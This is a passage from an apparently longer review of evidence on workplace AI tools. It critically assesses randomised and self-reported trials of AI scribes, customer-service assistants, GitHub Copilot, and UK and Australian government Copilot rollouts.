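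Other researchers are testing how employers can help employees use AI tools once everyone has access. Alfaro (2026), in *Moving Laggards*, registered a trial of reminders and training for employees who have the tools but haven't made them part of their work. Castro (2026), in *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations*, registered a trial at a commercial bank that has introduced an AI tool for assessing loans. In a random half of its branches, one employee will help colleagues use the tool. The researchers will measure how often loan officers use it and the quality of their decisions.

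## Trials in jobs where output can be counted or graded

The usage logs from the 66 firms show that licensed workers spent less time on email, but not what they produced in the time saved. Output is easier to measure in some jobs. Doctors write a note for every patient, support agents close individual chats, and programmers submit changes that their employer's software counts. In randomised trials in these jobs, assistants have usually sped up the step they were built for, but the gain over the whole job has often been much smaller. Quality has fallen in some trials.

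### Clinical notes drafted from a recording

The AI scribe is the closest match to an office writing assistant. It records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to correct, which is roughly what Copilot does with the transcript of a Teams call. *NEJM AI* published two randomised trials of AI scribes in 2025, one from Los Angeles and one from Wisconsin.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month trial in Los Angeles that began in November 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to three groups. One group received Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another received the competing product Nabla, and the control group wrote notes as usual. The researchers restricted the randomisation so that the groups started out similar in note-writing time, burnout and clinic days per week.

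The medical record system logs how long a doctor spends writing each note. In the Nabla group, the average fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The control group's average also fell, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds, so Nabla seems to have saved about 23 seconds a note. After adjustment, the researchers estimate that Nabla cut writing time by 9.5%, with a plausible range of 2 to 17%. For DAX Copilot, they estimate a cut of 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

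Doctors in the Nabla group averaged about 34 visits a week, so saving 23 seconds a note saved them 13 minutes a week. One reason the saving is so small is that they used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If it saved nothing on the other visits, it cut writing time by about a third in the visits where doctors used it. But low take-up can't be the only reason for small effects, because doctors used DAX Copilot slightly more often, in 33.5% of visits, and saved almost nothing. In *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging*, a randomised pilot of DAX, the median note became 35% shorter, but a change that large could easily have arisen by chance.

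Doctors using either product reported less burnout and lower workloads than the control group. Work exhaustion, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 points with DAX Copilot and 0.23 with Nabla relative to the control group, although the Nabla result was not quite statistically significant. Since DAX Copilot saved hardly any time, doctors may value something else about a scribe, such as not having to type while a patient is talking. They also knew which group they were in, and those pleased to get a new tool may have given more positive answers.

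The doctors reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and their scores were similar for both products. The most common inaccuracies were missing information and wrong pronouns. The trial recorded one mild patient safety event.

The Wisconsin trial, reported in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), was smaller but lasted longer, at 24 weeks. All 66 participants, who were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, eventually received a scribe made by Abridge. They were randomly assigned to start in week 1, 7 or 13, and those still waiting served as the control group. The university hospital and the US National Institutes of Health paid for the study, with no funding from Abridge.

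The scribe reduced time spent on notes by 20 minutes per eight-hour day. For someone who sees ten patients a day, that is two minutes per patient, about five times the saving with Nabla. Take-up was also much higher, at 71% of notes for the typical participant, compared with 30% for Nabla. The trial admitted only people who were willing to use the scribe, completed the training and averaged at least 20 patient visits a week. Raising Nabla's take-up to 71% would increase its saving only to about 55 seconds a note, so differences in the people, the products or the way time was measured must account for the rest of the gap.

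The estimated reduction in work outside working hours depended largely on a small share of extreme values. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) summarises the trial as having reduced such work by an average of 30 minutes. But Afshar and Baumann found that converting each person's logs to a standard eight-hour day had created some extreme values. For example, if someone has one hour of appointments and does an hour of notes that evening, such a conversion could turn the evening's work into eight hours. When the researchers dropped the highest 3% of observations, the saving shrank to 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. The saving in total note-writing time hardly changed when they dropped its extreme values.

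Burnout fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, from an average of about 2.5. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (p = 0.04), but this did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the researchers had set because they were testing two main outcomes. Rethinking Clinical Trials reports that the effects lasted, but everyone had the scribe from week 13, so the second half of the trial had no control group. The evidence that the effects lasted depends on assumptions about how burnout would have changed without the scribe.

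In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) reviewed 21 studies of clinical AI. They rated the Los Angeles trial as having a low risk of bias but had some concerns about the Wisconsin trial, partly because participants knew whether they had the scribe when they rated their own burnout. Participants in the Los Angeles trial knew this too. Gong and colleagues combined the two trials' results for work exhaustion with those of an uncontrolled study, which tested a GPT-4 tool for managing doctors' inboxes rather than a scribe. They found an average reduction of 0.35 points, but in a new workplace they would expect anything from a reduction of 1.03 to an increase of 0.33.

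Better evidence on note quality would help, because a faster note is worth little if it misleads the next doctor. A language model graded nearly 8,000 notes from the Wisconsin trial, giving them an average of 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy and its lowest average, 4.0, for how well they drew information together. Telling whether the scribe made notes better or worse would require similar scores for notes written without it.

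Afshar and Baumann compare billing accuracy for notes written with and without the scribe. Professional coders checked how well the diagnosis on the bill matched the note, and notes written with the scribe scored 6.9 out of 10, against 5.9 for the others. But practitioners chose when to use the scribe. If they used it more for straightforward visits, the difference would overstate its effect on accuracy.

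### Whether doctors saw more patients

Neither trial included the number of patients seen among its main outcomes, but a rough check of the Los Angeles figures shows no sign of a large increase. With about 79 doctors in each group, the DAX Copilot group had 24,700 visits and the Nabla group 23,700. Subtracting these from UCLA Health's rounded total of 72,000 leaves about 23,700 for the control group. Doctors vary so much in how many patients they see that a change of a few per cent could go unnoticed.

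A large increase would have been surprising anyway. Clinics book appointments in advance, so a doctor who finishes the notes early can't see another patient unless the clinic adds a slot. Thirteen minutes scattered across a week would rarely free enough time in one block for another appointment.

Larger studies without random assignment find small increases in billing. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a comparison of more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI scribes with 6,770 who did not. Users saw more patients, which brought in an extra $167 a month per user. Time spent on records after hours did not differ significantly between the groups. Only 32% of users used the scribe in more than half of their visits.

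At the University of California, San Francisco, doctors who adopted an AI scribe billed 5.8% more "relative value units", which US insurers use to set payments, than those who did not. The increase could come from seeing more patients or from writing fuller notes that justify a higher charge for the same visit. Doctors chose whether to adopt the scribe, and those planning to take on more work may have been more likely to do so.

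As the Wisconsin hospital system extended the AI scribe to 556 practitioners, it cut the number using a remote human scribe from 250 to 35 and reduced costs by $4.4 million. Replacing a human scribe with an AI one does not necessarily save doctors time, however. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* includes a pilot in one emergency department where doctors spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section for each adult patient with an AI scribe, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human one.

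### Suggested replies at Alibaba

Customer service has more complete records because software times every chat and customers can rate it. In Alibaba's trial with 5,940 new agents, about half received an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. *Generative AI in Action* reports that agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it. They used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats. About 18% of the agents with access never used one, and 6% used one in every chat.

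Access to the assistant reduced the time needed to identify the customer's problem by 7.9%, but the length of the whole chat by only 1.1%. Identifying the problem takes 36 seconds of an average chat lasting nearly eight minutes, so speeding up that step can't shorten the chat much. The assistant saved about three seconds on that step and about five on the whole chat, which suggests that it also saved a little time later in the chat. The researchers estimate that an agent who went from never using suggestions to using them in every chat would finish chats 4.1% faster.

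Access to the assistant improved customer ratings slightly, raising the average by 0.04 points on a five-point scale and reducing the share of low ratings by 1.2 percentage points, from 35%. It did not change how many customers left a rating, so a change in who responded probably doesn't explain the improvement. Access also did not change how often customers returned with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. The researchers point out that Alibaba's rules on refunds and exchanges stayed the same, so the assistant could help agents explain an answer but not offer a better one.

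The effect of access varied widely between agents. The researchers divided agents into five equal groups by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial, and the table gives the effect for each group.

| Rating before the trial | Time to identify the problem | Length of whole chat | Customer rating, out of 5 | Customers returning within three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | −5.7% | +0.81 | No clear change |
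| Second fifth | −10.4% | No clear change | +0.19 | No clear change |
| Middle fifth | −10.9% | −2.3% | +0.08 | No clear change |
| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | No clear change | −0.28 | +0.9 percentage points |

These results fit the pattern at the American support centre and in several laboratory experiments, where weaker workers gained most. They also suggest that the assistant made the best agents worse. Alibaba's agents handle nearly three chats at once, and the researchers think the best ones used the assistant to start on other customers' chats, leaving the first customer waiting. Among the top fifth, using the assistant increased the time spent away from a chat by an estimated 27%, though this is significant only at the 10% level. Customers also came back within ten minutes more often.

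Luck may also explain part of the pattern, because an agent's monthly average is based on only the one chat in seven or so that gets a rating. Agents in the bottom fifth one month will tend to do better the next, and those in the top fifth will tend to do worse, whether or not they have an assistant. Control agents with similar earlier ratings should change in the same way, so subtracting their change should make the estimated effects smaller than the changes among agents with the assistant.

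The published effects are at least as large as the raw changes among agents with the assistant. In the bottom fifth, these agents improved from an average of 2.18 to 2.98, a rise of 0.80, and the estimated effect is 0.81. In the top fifth, their average fell by 0.16, and the estimated effect is a fall of 0.28. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that low-rated control agents did not improve at all and top-rated ones became even better. The comparison is only approximate because the averages and the regression weight agents differently. But some of the gain at the bottom and the loss at the top could be luck evening out, so the direction of the pattern is more believable than its size.

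### An AI agent with a human supervisor

Alibaba's second experiment tested a system that talked to customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 service workers over 17 days in August 2024. The company randomly gave 302 of them an AI agent that handled standard problems from start to finish while they supervised. The chats it handled made up less than a tenth of the total. These workers handled all other chats themselves, and the control group worked without the agent.

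The AI agent shortened the average chat and had little effect on how often customers returned with the same problem. However, customers gave substantially lower ratings to the kinds of chat it handled. The earlier assistant had raised ratings, but a human worker decided what to send. With the AI agent, a customer could be several messages into a frustrating conversation before a worker stepped in.

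Supervisors usually preserved the quality of service when software passed them a chat because the problem was beyond the AI agent's ability. They were less successful when it passed them a chat because the customer was already annoyed, and in those cases they sent fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. Ratings stayed higher when supervisors took over early on their own initiative.

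That is a sensible argument for stepping in sooner, but the trial didn't randomise which chats went wrong or when supervisors took over. Angry customers are harder to please whenever a supervisor steps in, and supervisors may have picked chats they thought they could save. Pay may also matter. Workers earned a quality bonus on their ordinary chats, but their pay for chats suited to the AI agent depended on the number completed, which would give them less reason to spend ten minutes calming someone down.

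The AI agent also improved service in chats it took no part in. With fewer customers to answer, workers switched away from their remaining chats less often and gave them more attention. Across all chats, service became faster with no material change in quality, but customers who dealt with the AI agent got poorer service. Wang and colleagues focus on differences between kinds of chat rather than in workers' skill, so their trial provides little evidence on whether assistants harm the best workers.

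### Product proposals at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the household goods maker. At a one-day workshop in 2024, they developed ideas for new products in their own part of the business, and graders scored their proposals. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side.

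The 2025 working paper covers 776 participants and measures quality in standard deviations from the average proposal by a person working alone without AI. Pairs without AI scored 0.24 higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. A gain of 0.37 would move an average proposal ahead of about 64% of those written alone without AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, individuals with AI took 16% less time and pairs with AI took 13% less.

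Once someone had AI, adding a second person did little to raise the average quality of proposals, although pairs with AI were the most likely to produce one of the very best. AI also helped people work outside their speciality. Researchers without it tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff marketing ones, but both groups produced a more balanced mix when they used it. Employees who seldom worked on new products improved enough with AI to match more experienced colleagues.

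Participants did a set exercise rather than months of ordinary work, and the company gave them a suitable problem, time to work on it and training in prompting the assistant. They didn't have to win a budget for the idea, get it through safety tests or persuade a shop to stock it. The proposals written with AI were also much longer, which may have made them seem more thorough. The experiment is good evidence that AI can improve a first proposal, but it can't show whether a company using AI would launch better products. It also can't show that one person with AI can replace a pair, because colleagues do much of their useful work after the first proposal.

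### Code changes in three companies

The trials by Cui and colleagues, published in *Management Science* in 2026, were closer to ordinary work. They covered 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed company. Some developers received GitHub Copilot before others, and the researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week. The estimated effect of using Copilot was positive in all three trials, but the estimates were very imprecise.

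| Company | Effect of use on completed pull requests | Standard error | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% | 13 points | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | +18% | 19 points | −19% to +55% |
| Unnamed company | +54% | 43 points | −30% to +138% |
| All three combined | +26% | 10 points | +6% to +46% |

Only the Microsoft result is distinguishable from zero on its own. The combined estimate of 26% more output makes a real increase likely, but a manager could easily get a quarter of that. Output varies so much between developers and from week to week that the margin of error is wide even with thousands of participants. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it. An increase in pull requests may not mean an equal increase in finished software.

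### What carries over to office work

Part of the variation in these results comes from how much of the job the tool could help with. A coding assistant can help with much of what a programmer writes, whereas Alibaba's first assistant mainly helped with a step that takes up 8% of a chat. Most office workers are probably more like Alibaba's agents in this respect, so their total output is unlikely to rise by as much as the 15% at the American support centre or the 26% among programmers.

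Low take-up is also likely to carry over to other jobs. Doctors in Los Angeles used AI scribes in about a third of visits, although they had to write a note after each one. Alibaba's agents ignored most of the suggestions already on their screens. The workers at the 66 firms, who used Copilot in 41% of weeks, were therefore not unusually slow to adopt a new tool. It is less clear whether more use would help, because people tend to use a tool where it works best.

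Although AI scribes and meeting assistants are similar, the clinical results on writing time apply only partly to office meetings. Doctors have to write up every consultation, so a usable draft saves them work. Many office meetings end without anyone writing minutes. A summary of such a meeting may be useful, but it saves no writing time and takes a few minutes to read. The saving should be closer to the doctors' for staff who must document each conversation, such as social workers, recruiters and insurance assessors.

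Doctors can also check AI-written notes more easily, because they were in the room and can spot a missing symptom, at least while they remember the visit clearly. Someone who uses Copilot to catch up on a missed meeting has no memory to check the summary against. The occasional errors doctors reported are therefore more reason for caution about summaries of missed meetings than about notes of meetings the reader attended.

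Weaker workers gained more in customer service, programming and the Procter & Gamble exercise, so the same probably holds for some office writing. But Alibaba's agents had all been in the job for less than a year, so even its "top performers" were beginners by the standards of most offices. The trial can't show whether an assistant would help or hinder an accountant with 20 years' experience.

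## Government trials and self-reported time savings

UK public bodies have run some of the largest Copilot trials. The time savings they published range from about an hour a week at the tax authority to more than three and a half hours in the National Health Service (NHS). Most of these figures are self-reported, meaning workers estimated in a survey or diary how much time the tool had saved them. The tax authority, which had the lowest figure, was the only one to allocate all its licences at random.

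### A lottery at the tax authority

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) randomly allocated 3,000 Copilot licences across its departmental roles in the third phase of its trial. After HMRC adjusted for uneven use and survey-response bias, participants' self-reported savings were 2–3% of their working week, or about 60 minutes for full-time staff, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*.

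Some licence holders use the tool far more than others, and the heavy users are probably the most willing to answer a survey about it. A simple average of the answers would then over-represent heavy users. Collab365's summary gives the purpose of HMRC's adjustment but not the calculation. A common method is to use usage records to weight each group's answers by its share of all licence holders.

Suppose 80% of the people who answer a survey are regular users who report saving 100 minutes a week, and the other 20% are occasional users who report saving 20. The simple average is 84 minutes. If usage records show that only 40% of licence holders are regular users, 30% are occasional users and 30% never open the tool, the weighted average is 46 minutes (0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 0).

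Weighting adjusts for who responds to a survey, but it doesn't correct respondents' errors in estimating the time they saved. If the regular users in the example actually saved 50 minutes, the weighted average should be 26 minutes. Errors of that size are possible, since the freelancers in Microsoft's early study estimated their savings at three times the real figure.

Random allocation doesn't solve this problem either if an employer asks only the licensed workers how much time they saved, because it then makes no use of the control group. Collab365 calls HMRC's study a controlled trial, but participants reported the saving of an hour a week themselves, and it isn't a measured difference between them and colleagues without licences.

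The lottery gave licences to ordinary staff and not just to people who had asked for one, so the result should be closer to what a general rollout would achieve. Including ordinary staff may be why HMRC's figure is low, but the type of work could also explain it. In a larger trial across government, tax workers reported the smallest saving of any group, 11 minutes a day, according to Microsoft. That is 55 minutes a week, almost the same as HMRC's estimate.

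### Volunteers and a random sample at the business department

From October to December 2024, the Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to 1,000 UK-based staff. About 70% were volunteers, and the department chose the other 30% at random. The random sample was meant to make the pilot more representative of the department (Department for Business and Trade, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, 2025), but it did not create a control group.

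The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November, recording each task for which they used Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without the tool. It received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%. Only 54 of them (18%) came from the randomly chosen staff. About 35% of the volunteers returned a diary, compared with 18% of the random group.

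The department decided not to weight the results, because satisfaction did not differ significantly between volunteers and randomly chosen staff. But with only 54 people in one group, the test could easily have missed a real difference. It also compared the two groups' training hours and number of recorded tasks, but its list of tests does not include time saved.

The department was stricter about what counted as a saving. If someone did not use Copilot's output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, it counted the time spent as a loss. A 30-minute task that would have taken 90 minutes by hand would normally count as a saving of 60 minutes, but if the worker threw the result away, it counted as a loss of 30 minutes. The table shows how this changed the average for some of the tasks.

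| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The published results don't include a weekly total, but multiplying each average by the number of times staff recorded the task gives a rough total of about 4.6 hours per diary before the adjustment and 2 hours after it. The adjustment may be too large, because it counts every new task as worthless. But it shows how much a survey can overstate the benefit if it leaves out discarded output and extra work.

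The two-hour average also covers only people who returned a diary. If everyone else saved nothing, the average across the pilot would be about 40 minutes.

### Timed exercises and quality checks

The department knew that enthusiasm could bias the diaries, so it also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst scored each piece of work from 1 to 5 without knowing which group had produced it.

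| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy, with and without | Quality, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 and 2.5 | 4 and 3 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 and 4 | 4.7 and 3.5 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 and 5 | 1 and 2 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 and 2.7 | 1.5 and 2.7 |

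Copilot did well on summaries. It produced slides faster, but they were much less accurate. People with Copilot were slower at data analysis and did worse work, although diary keepers had reported saving an unadjusted two hours per task.

With so few people, one unusually skilled participant could change any of these averages. Licence holders also suggested the colleagues who worked without Copilot, so the two groups were not randomly assigned. The department therefore treats the exercises only as a supplement to the diaries.

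In the diaries, 22% of respondents said they had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact, 43% said they had not, and the rest were unsure, had not used it or did not answer. Staff spent less time checking 51% of the emails they wrote with Copilot than they would have otherwise. The drafts may have needed less checking, or staff may have trusted them too readily.

The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, but productivity may still have changed. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) lists the trial's aims as learning about use, time savings and satisfaction, and the department collected little data on output. It asked six colleagues without licences, and none had noticed any improvement among Copilot users. Some users said they had spent the saved time on more strategic work, while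 others had gone to training sessions or taken a lunchtime walk.

### Twenty-six minutes a day across government

The business department's pilot was part of a trial with 20,000 licences across 12 government organisations, including HMRC and the Department for Work and Pensions. The trial ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024 and had no comparison group. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day.

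That figure comes from one survey question, which 7,115 users answered near the end of the trial. They chose a range for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service used the midpoint of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. It chose ranges because time savings are hard to estimate precisely.

Counting the top range as 60 minutes understates the largest reported savings. But the lowest range starts at zero, so respondents could not report that Copilot had slowed them down. In the business department's adjusted diary results, scheduling took more than half an hour longer per task with Copilot, and Copilot saved no time on presentations. Users in the cross-government survey reported saving 9 minutes on scheduling and 19 on presentations.

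The people who answered were also unusually active users. Only 2% of them had not used Copilot, while usage records show that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't answer the survey saved no time, the average across all 20,000 licences would be 46 minutes a week, not 130. The average that all licence holders would have reported is probably between the two.

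Usage records from the business department give another reason to doubt the reported saving of 26 minutes a day. Its licence holders averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day, so each action would have had to save about 23 minutes. Summarising a long report might save that much, but correcting the tone of an email would not. The department's average does not account for leave or part-time work, and its staff may have used Copilot less than staff elsewhere.

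The Government Digital Service acknowledged that it could not tell how people had spent the time they saved. Press reports can easily omit such cautions. Computer Weekly, for example, described the results as "demonstrating" that civil servants could save nearly two weeks a year.

### Comparing users with non-users

Between October 2024 and March 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave 3,549 Microsoft 365 Copilot licences to head-office staff, first come, first served, often after a manager or colleague had put them forward. The department's *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares survey answers from 1,716 users with those from 2,535 staff without Copilot in similar grades and business areas. The main time measure was how long people in both groups said they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information.

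The estimated saving was 10 minutes a day before any adjustment, and only 11 after controlling for grade, age, job and similar characteristics. Controlling for interest in AI raised it to 19, the figure the department published. The department suggests that people keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks when they don't have Copilot, so a comparison with average non-users understates the saving.

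The department chose this analysis before collecting the data, so it could not have picked the most flattering result afterwards. But it asked users to recall their initial interest after months of using Copilot, and those who came to like the tool may remember having been keener than they were. Users and non-users also differed more in initial interest than in any other characteristic the department compared, so the estimate depends heavily on adjusting for it correctly. The department had no measurements from before the trial that could show whether the adjustment was correct.

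It is also unclear whether 19 minutes is a daily total. The department reports it as a daily saving "across 8 routine tasks", which would be 95 minutes a week. But 19 is also the average of the separate estimates for the eight tasks, which range from 9 minutes a day for meeting summaries to 26 for searching and add up to 155. A daily saving of 155 minutes is hard to believe, especially as only 30% of users said they saved over an hour. The survey recorded time in broad ranges and may not have measured these differences well.

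When asked directly how much time they saved, users gave a higher figure than the published estimate. Applying the cross-government trial's midpoint method to their answers gives about 37 minutes a day, nearly twice that estimate.

The department lists several reasons why such answers may be too favourable. One is acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree or answer positively whatever one thinks. Another is that users may have wanted to keep their licences. The survey ran in late February, a few weeks before the trial ended, and 77% of users said they were extremely interested in an extension.

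This department's trial lacked HMRC's lottery, and HMRC's lacked a survey of non-users. An employer could run a proper experiment by allocating licences at random and then asking both groups how long they spent on their tasks. People would still misremember their hours, but ordinary memory errors should be similar in both groups and largely cancel out. The results would still be biased if licence holders understated their hours to keep the tool.

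### The NHS and Australia

The NHS gave Copilot to more than 30,000 staff in 90 organisations. A UK government press release, *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*, puts the average potential time saving at 43 minutes a day or more, or 215 minutes a week. It doesn't explain alongside the figure how the NHS measured the saving, so the result is hard to compare with those from other trials.

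The press release equates 43 minutes a day with five weeks a year, which is correct only for someone who works all 52 weeks. It also projects that a full rollout could save up to 400,000 hours a month. About 28,000 people would save that much at 43 minutes a day, and slightly more people than that took part in the trial. NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* raises the projection to "millions of hours" a month. That fits the daily figure better, since 505,000 people saving 43 minutes a day would save about 7 million hours a month.

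The smaller projection seems to come from a separate calculation. According to Pharmacy Business' *AI-powered support can help NHS save 43 minutes per employee*, it includes 271,000 hours from summarising email chains and 83,333 from taking notes. Saving five minutes on each of a million meetings would give the same note-taking figure, so that figure looks more like an estimate based on round assumptions than a measurement.

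Australia's government also ran a trial without random allocation in 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) used surveys and consultations with over 2,000 participants from more than 50 agencies. Participants liked Copilot but used it only moderately, according to the agency's *Evaluation findings*. Poor performance in Excel and access problems in Outlook limited their use. A favourable opinion of the tool is therefore weak evidence that someone relies on it.

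### The case for asking staff

Surveys are quick and cheap, don't require access to detailed logs, and suit small organisations. UK Export Finance, a government body, had only 30 licences for the trial described in its *How can GenerativeAI help UKEF staff work more efficiently day-to-day?* (2025). It used surveys and interviews to learn how easy staff found the tool and what worked well. A randomised trial with 30 licences would probably have been too small to detect a saving of an hour a week.

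Staff can also explain benefits that logs don't record. At the business department, a user with a hearing disability could relax more in meetings because Copilot would capture anything they missed, and a colleague with dyslexia felt more confident about reporting. At the Department for Work and Pensions, a user with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder found it easier to focus when many people were talking. Neurodiverse staff at the business department were significantly more likely than others to recommend Copilot. That department ran dozens of such comparisons, so this result could be due to chance, but the interviews make it more believable.

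Surveys can be useful even without estimates of time saved. They can measure satisfaction, which matters to an employer even if output stays the same. In the cross-government survey, 82% of users did not want to go back to working without Copilot. Surveys can also help employers learn why people don't use a tool. In HMRC's trial, 46% of non-users cited concerns about security and data privacy, which an employer can address with clearer rules.

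### Weekly savings and the decisions that followed

The table converts the UK figures to minutes per five-day week.

| Trial | How staff got licences | Minutes saved per week | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMRC, third phase | At random | About 60 | Participants' estimates, adjusted for uneven use and survey bias |
| Business department | 70% volunteers, 30% at random | About 120 | Calculated from the diaries, after removing unused and new work |
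| Cross-government | Varied by department | 130 | Users' estimates, with no comparison group |
| Work and pensions department | First come, first served | 95 | Survey comparison with non-users, adjusted for interest in AI |
| NHS | Not at random | 215 | Government announcement |

Self-reports do not always give higher figures than logs. The hour reported at HMRC is less than the 84 minutes a week that a licence saved on email alone in the 66-firm trial. But the table compares different jobs and different groups of respondents, so it can't show how much of the variation comes from the tool. Three of the trials also overlap, because the two departments were part of the cross-government trial.

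Employers have nevertheless committed to large rollouts after these trials. Microsoft reports that nine of the 12 organisations in the cross-government trial kept their licences and that the UK government expanded to 31,000 licences. In October 2025 HMRC began its own rollout with 32,000 licences, planning to reach 50,000 in 2026. It required staff to complete a 90-minute training course first.

Horton (2025) reports in *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* that HMRC cited a pilot that projected savings of two million hours a year. Spread over 50,000 licences and 44 working weeks, that is about 55 minutes per licence per week, close to the estimate from the randomly allocated licences. HMRC's plan therefore did not depend on the much larger savings reported elsewhere.

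The NHS made a far bigger commitment in June 2026, when it announced Copilot for 505,000 clinicians and support staff. Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*, links the decision to the saving of 43 minutes a day reported in the trial. If the true saving were closer to HMRC's hour a week, the rollout would free about 2 million hours a month instead of 7 million. If the NHS introduces the licences in stages, it could measure the saving by randomising the order in which staff receive them and comparing the work of those who have Copilot with that of those still waiting, as the Wisconsin hospital did with its AI scribe.

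## Usage logs and employment records without random assignment

Most of the randomised office trials tested tools from 2023 and 2024. For newer tools, and for effects on pay, researchers have mainly had to study people who chose how much to use AI. Usage logs show heavy users doing more in their office programs and programmers writing far more code. Software releases have risen much less, and Danish employment records show no measurable effect on earnings or hours. In all these studies, people with more work to do may have used AI more often, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra activity the tools caused.

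### More activity among heavy Copilot users

In August 2026 Scott Counts and co-authors at Microsoft reported how people's activity in Microsoft 365 changed after they started using AI. Heavy users, who used the AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks, performed 21.2% more actions in programs for creating content and 7.1% more in communication programs, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions shows how people really use workplace AI*. Reading and organising email fell.

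The estimates come from difference-in-differences, the method Brynjolfsson and colleagues used at the support centre. This method can't separate the tool's effect from a change in workload that affects only the people who take up the tool. Suppose an analyst has to write a long report in March. She will do 30% more in Word that month with or without Copilot, but the report also leads her to open Copilot every day. A colleague who was equally busy until March has no report to write and doesn't use Copilot. When the two are compared, the whole 30% would be counted as an effect of Copilot. Checking their earlier activity wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two looked the same until March.

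Defining heavy users by what they did after adoption makes this bias more likely. Someone who takes a month's leave or whose main project ends will do less in Word and is also less likely to reach 100 uses of Copilot. The heavy-user group therefore contains fewer people whose workload fell, while the comparison group may contain the usual share. Assigning licences by lottery avoids this because, on average, the licensed and control groups contain equal shares of workers who are about to get busier.

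*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company that ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer nearly doubled, and the researchers estimate that adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 42% on average. The heaviest quarter of users produced about three times as much as before in both the first month after adoption and the ninth. Average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing.

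The researchers treat the differences between the groups as descriptive, warning that heavy use may result from high productivity as much as cause it. The differences therefore don't establish that light users should use AI more. Before adoption, the light and average users' output had followed a similar path to that of developers who never adopted AI. The future heavy users' output had swung between about half and 1.8 times what the comparison would predict. The lack of a steady rise towards adoption is reassuring, but such erratic output makes a poor baseline for measuring a gain.

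### More actions and more finished work

Even if Copilot caused all of the 21% increase in actions, heavy users may not have produced 21% more work. An action is a small step that the software records, such as an edit. A worker who pastes in a generated draft, corrects the tone, deletes a paragraph and then restores it could record more actions than someone who typed the same report unaided. Collab365 Spaces similarly points out that counting sessions doesn't show whether drafts got better or needed less reviewing.

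The fall in reading and organising email agrees with the 66-firm trial, in which a licence reduced email time by 12%. The increase in content work may also be compatible with that trial. Dillon and colleagues detected no change in the quantity or mix of people's tasks, but their main estimates average over everyone with a licence. If a third of licensed workers were heavy users who did 21% more in Word, and the others did no more than before, the average increase would be 7%. The trial's estimate for time spent in Word was also 7%, though it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

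The two results could both be right, because the trial's main email results leave out new messages. However, only the study without random assignment provides clear evidence that communication increased. If heavy users did start more conversations, the time their colleagues spent on them may have offset some of the time the users saved on reading.

### What people ask for

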